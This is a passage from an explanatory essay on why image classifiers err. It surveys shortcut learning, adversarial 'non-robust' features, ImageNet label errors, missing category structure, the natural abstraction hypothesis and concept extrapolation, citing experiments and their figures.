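| Missing abstraction | The network has not learned how categories relate | Mistakes cross broad categories, and teaching the relations reduces them |

### Easy features win

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small network learned location, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

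Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right rule, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". In their account, a network learns whichever rule is easiest. That depends on the network's design, its training data, the loss function and the procedure that adjusts its weights. A convolutional network, for example, could not have taken the location shortcut. Cross-entropy loss makes shortcuts more likely, because it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple feature that works.

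This theory explains nothing if the only sign that a feature is "easy" is that networks learn it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) avoid this circularity in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by controlling two properties of a feature separately. These are its predictivity, which is how often it alone indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They changed availability by, for example, making the feature larger.

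They drew pictures that each contained a coloured square and a coloured circle. The square's colour indicated the right label 90% of the time. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on it too much, even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. Some use of a weaker clue is sensible, so the researchers compared each network with the best possible classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{best}}$$

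In further tests on artificial data, this bias grew with the number of layers, while purely linear models had little of it.

A similar test on Waterbirds kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how often the background matched. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched photographs fell much more steeply than it would for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those photographs.

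Predictivity also has a large effect. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid semi-transparent patterns over photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They varied how often the pattern matched the class, and fitted a last layer to seven fixed feature sets, most from pretrained networks. The table shows the averages. In the last two columns, every test photograph has the pattern of a wrong class.

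| Training images with a matching pattern | Accuracy, patterns as in training | Accuracy, wrong pattern | Answers that follow the wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

With ten classes, a pattern that matches the label 10% of the time carries no information about it. As the patterns became more reliable, accuracy rose on images like the training ones and fell on images whose pattern conflicted with the label. Anyone who looked only at accuracy on images like the training ones would have chosen the classifiers that depended most on the pattern.

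Training whole networks on uninformative patterns protected them only briefly. After one more pass through images with highly predictive patterns, their accuracy on conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7%. The patterns are artificial, and few real backgrounds predict the label as reliably, but the result suggests that fine-tuning a carefully trained network on biased photographs can quickly remove this protection.

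Shortcut learning explains the hummingbird feeders well, and also why different models tend to have large spurious gaps in the same classes. But Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they conclude that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution. The network in the house finch test depended more on the bird than on the spurious feature. Their other main example, the preference for texture, is also in dispute, since Burgert and colleagues found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape.

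### Real patterns that people ignore

Calling a feature a shortcut assumes that the classifier should have used a different one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training a classifier to predict labels does not favour features that people recognise, such as ears or a tail, over others that predict the label equally well.

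Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong label. Many researchers had treated these as aberrations. Ilyas and colleagues think the changes exploit real patterns in the data. For two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

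$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Suppose a faint pattern averages +0.4 in photographs of cats and −0.4 in photographs of dogs, so its usefulness is 0.4. If an invisible change to a photograph can shift the pattern's value by 0.6 in either direction, its usefulness falls to −0.2 in the worst case. The feature is therefore useful but not robust.

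To test whether such features are enough for classification, they chose a new label for each training image and altered the image invisibly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then trained a new network on these images and labels. To a person, the training set looked completely mislabelled. In one version the new labels were random, and in another every image of a class got the same wrong label. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs with their correct labels. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

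| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, relying on the visible features would make a network do worse than guessing. If every dog in training is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds in unaltered photographs.

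This doesn't apply to every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some examples work without useful features. The features also aren't necessarily alien to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes some features that respond to small patterns linked to visible ones, and others that respond to artefacts of the dataset. An artefact would still count as useful here because the test photographs came from the same collection.

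Feeders are visible to people, so the experiment is not direct evidence about them, but the argument still applies. Feeders attract hummingbirds and predict the hummingbird label in ImageNet. Someone looking for gardens that hummingbirds visit would want a classifier to respond to feeders. On this view, "spurious" describes a mismatch between a feature and a human purpose, and the correlation itself is as real as any other.

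*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use the invisible features in their own categories if they could recognise them. The answer matters little to most users, because they need the human category. Someone counting hummingbirds needs an empty feeder to count as zero, however well feeders predict hummingbirds elsewhere. A hospital needs a pneumonia detector to respond to signs of pneumonia rather than to features that identify which hospital an image came from. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable models will require people to build human assumptions into training.

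Two findings count against a strong form of their view. Their basic model of training distinguishes features only by predictive value, but Hermann and colleagues found that a feature's availability can outweigh its predictive value. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the contributions of spurious patterns from a network, its ordinary accuracy barely changed. Those patterns may have been real, but they added little information beyond what the object already provided.

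### How much of the error is in the labels?

Both accounts assume that the classifier was wrong, which is often untrue. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph that ImageNet labels "bee" but ViT-3B, a large vision transformer, classified as "fly". The insect was a bee-fly, which is a type of fly. The paper's expert panel also supplied the explanations used earlier to check the automatic sorting of mistakes.

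ViT-3B disagreed with ImageNet's label on 10.5% of the validation photographs. Its error rate was 3.7% on a subset of 20,000 photographs when any correct label counted. The panel reviewed all 676 remaining apparent mistakes and set aside 298 (44%) because the model's answer was right, the case was unclear or the original label was faulty. This lowered the error rate to 2.1%, roughly four-fifths below the original 10.5%. The comparison is approximate because the 10.5% figure covers the full validation set.

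The panel attributed 64% of the remaining 378 mistakes to confusion between similar classes and 13.8% to spurious correlations, which is under 8% of all 676. It judged that 41% of the 378 would be obvious mistakes to anyone who understood the classes. However, the review could only raise the network's measured accuracy, because the panel didn't recheck photographs where the network's prediction matched ImageNet's label.

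Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing on ImageNet's list. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others required investigation. The researchers traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the animal as a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same.

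The new labels raised accuracy by 5–6% for chatbots that accept images but by at most 1.2% for networks trained on labelled photographs, a small gain if about 12% of the old labels were wrong. Those networks had probably learned ImageNet's labelling conventions, including the errors, and so lost credit for answers that had matched a wrong label. If so, the errors are a fault of the training data as well as of the test.

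Estimates of how many photographs have several valid labels vary widely. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) gives about 16% for ImageNet, using labels from a project whose raters reviewed only labels that models had proposed. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) gives roughly 40%, but for only 625 of the classes. Volkov and colleagues counted the objects that a person notices at once, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed their figure. Their seven annotators were not experts in most of the subject matter, and the model suggestions they saw may have influenced them.

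Label errors are more common in some difficult datasets than in others. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that classifiers find difficult. Raters in an earlier project had accepted none of the proposed labels for 39% of the ImageNet photographs the paper matched, compared with 6% across ImageNet's validation set. Many of those photographs are probably hard because their labels are wrong. In ImageNet-A, wrong labels were no more common than in ImageNet, so networks' low scores there must mostly reflect real mistakes.

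Some labels are true but at a different level of the taxonomy from the best answer. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists an agaric labelled "mushroom" and a black and gold garden spider labelled just "garden spider". ImageNet also has classes for the narrower names, so a classifier that gives the more precise answer is marked wrong.

Taxonomies also mix biological categories with everyday ones. A salmon can be grouped with other animals or, as food, with bread. If a tree allows each class only one parent, its designers have to choose one grouping, and a classifier that follows the other appears to make severe mistakes. Such faults distort inconsistency rates and LCA distances more than they distort plain accuracy.

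Labelling problems cannot explain the controlled experiments. When Xiao and colleagues pasted the same dog onto two backgrounds, the correct label was "dog" both times, and no relabelling would make "insect" right. Better labels would reduce the number of errors on ImageNet and make the rest easier to interpret, but classifiers would still depend on backgrounds.

### Are the broader categories missing?

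In *AI's vision problem*, an article in the University of Richmond's magazine, Robbins attributes the errors to what networks never have to learn. To tell cats from elephants, a network needs only patterns that lead to the right label, and it doesn't need to know that cats are more like dogs than like elephants. People learn about elephants along with other animals, including their sizes and habitats. According to Robbins, many systems would therefore mistake a hairless cat for an elephant, while one that saw more as people do might mistake it for a tiger.

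The article reports no measurements, and the hairless cat example fits other explanations too. Hermann and colleagues use the same animal to illustrate shortcut learning, because its wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's. A network might mistake the cat for an elephant because it has no category for cat-like animals, or because it has one but gives the skin more weight.

The experiments partly support this view. Training on human similarity judgements, which Robbins recommends, helped the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, and the networks in BREEDS did much worse on unfamiliar members of a superclass. But retraining the last layer reversed most of that drop, and few of the mistakes that Alsallakh and colleagues examined confused natural objects with artefacts. Some networks therefore seem to have had the features for broad categories without fully using them, much like the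 chatbots that could place a species in its taxonomy from its name but not from its photograph.

People may not have a single set of upper-level categories. Robbins points out that a mug belongs with other drinkware when you fill a cupboard, but with anything of a similar size and shape when you pack a box. A network whose groupings differ from WordNet's may have learned a grouping that people also use for some purposes.

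### Do learned concepts converge on human ones?

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask a broader version of this question. It is easier to give a system an instruction about birds or about harm if it already has a concept that matches ours.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect a match. An abstraction is a summary that discards most details and keeps what is useful for prediction. For example, predicting how a gear will turn its neighbours requires knowing its angle but not the positions of its atoms. The hypothesis is that some summaries are natural, meaning that a wide variety of intelligent systems will come to use them. If "bird" is one of these, a capable network should learn it even if nobody teaches it the word.

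The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems converge on the same abstractions because the systems are alike, not because the world is already divided that way. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop will not have the concept "laptop". Memory limits and different goals also affect which abstractions a system forms, as the essay illustrates with a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares.

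In the game, a player scores by making the top half black and the bottom half white. A program with unlimited memory can store a separate instruction for every square and needs no concept of a half, but a program that has to be short will use "top half" and "bottom half". If the goal changes to a white rim and a black centre, a short program will use "rim" and "centre" instead. The essay warns that if the hypothesis requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

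A reply below the essay accepts only some of these conditions. It agrees that systems need to share most of an environment, but argues that different senses matter less as capability grows, since people came to use infrared and radio waves without being able to see them. It also argues that different goals and constraints should not prevent convergence if they demand general-purpose abilities, and that a failure to converge in that case would count as evidence against the hypothesis. The grid game is too narrow to demand such abilities. The claim is therefore testable in principle, but a defender could blame any failure to converge on a lack of general ability unless someone first specifies how much is enough.

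Image classifiers can provide only limited evidence either way. Most are trained on human labels, so when their categories match ours, the match may come from the labels. DINOv2 provides better evidence because it was trained without labels, and its judgements of broad similarity came fairly close to those of individual people. But people chose and framed the photographs it was trained on. CLIP is less independent of human categories than DINOv2 because it was also trained on captions, which are full of them.

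Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with different designs learn similar non-robust features, which are patterns that people can't see. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. It also suggests that photographs contain shared regularities that human concepts don't capture, so a network could learn all the ones we use and still rely on others.

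The failures are weak evidence against the hypothesis for a different reason. A network that sorts still photographs into 1,000 classes is a narrow system, and its errors show which features determined its answer, not which ones it had learned. It could label an empty feeder "hummingbird" and still have a good internal concept of a bird. Even if its concept of a bird were perfect, we would learn little from it about concepts such as harm or consent, which no photograph can define.

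### Keeping several hypotheses

Even if a network can learn the human concept, it may instead learn a different rule that fits the training data. Concept extrapolation addresses this by looking for several such rules instead of settling on one. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, illustrates the idea with an old and probably untrue story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather.

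They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, then fine-tuned a CLIP model to separate them. The model classified the training pictures perfectly but failed on unlabelled pictures in which tanks and brightness went together less consistently. Their algorithm then searched for a second rule that also explained the labels, and picked out the unlabelled pictures on which the two rules disagreed most. A person shown a dark picture of a tank and a bright picture of a forest can see at once which rule is intended.

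Suppose 100 unlabelled pictures include 40 bright tanks, 10 dark tanks, 10 bright forests and 40 dark forests. A brightness rule and a tank rule agree on 80 of them, so labels for those pictures wouldn't help to choose between the rules. A label for any of the other 20 would show which rule is intended. The method uses human effort where the training data don't distinguish between the rules. As the stars and moons example shows, the pictures alone can't identify the intended rule.

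The demonstration is a company's own account of one artificial case, without accuracy figures or enough technical detail to repeat it. The method also depends on finding the right rule among the candidates. For the stars and moons, a search that stopped after two rules might return location and the number of white pixels but miss shape. The unlabelled pictures must also include exceptions, because if every feeder has a hummingbird beside it, the two rules will always give the same label. If a rule relied on patterns people can't see, the person would see which pictures the rules label differently but not what sets those pictures apart.

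### Separating ease from predictive value

Shortcut learning and the "real features" account both predict that a classifier will use backgrounds, so finding that it does doesn't show which account is right. Their predictions differ when a background becomes harder to extract but remains just as informative. Hermann and colleagues came close to testing this when they shrank the backgrounds in Waterbirds and found that accuracy improved on birds with mismatched backgrounds. But a small patch of forest may also be harder to tell from a small patch of lake, so shrinking the backgrounds may have made them less predictive too.

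A better experiment would first measure how well the background predicts the bird's label. Researchers would make two versions of the Waterbirds training set, one with large areas of background and one with small areas, and train networks on the backgrounds alone. They would adjust the pictures until those networks predicted the label equally well from either version. Then they would train new networks on the complete pictures and test them all on the same pictures of birds against mismatched backgrounds. If only predictive value matters, both groups should make about the same number of mistakes. If the networks trained with large backgrounds make more, ease of extraction has a separate effect, as the shortcut learning account predicts.
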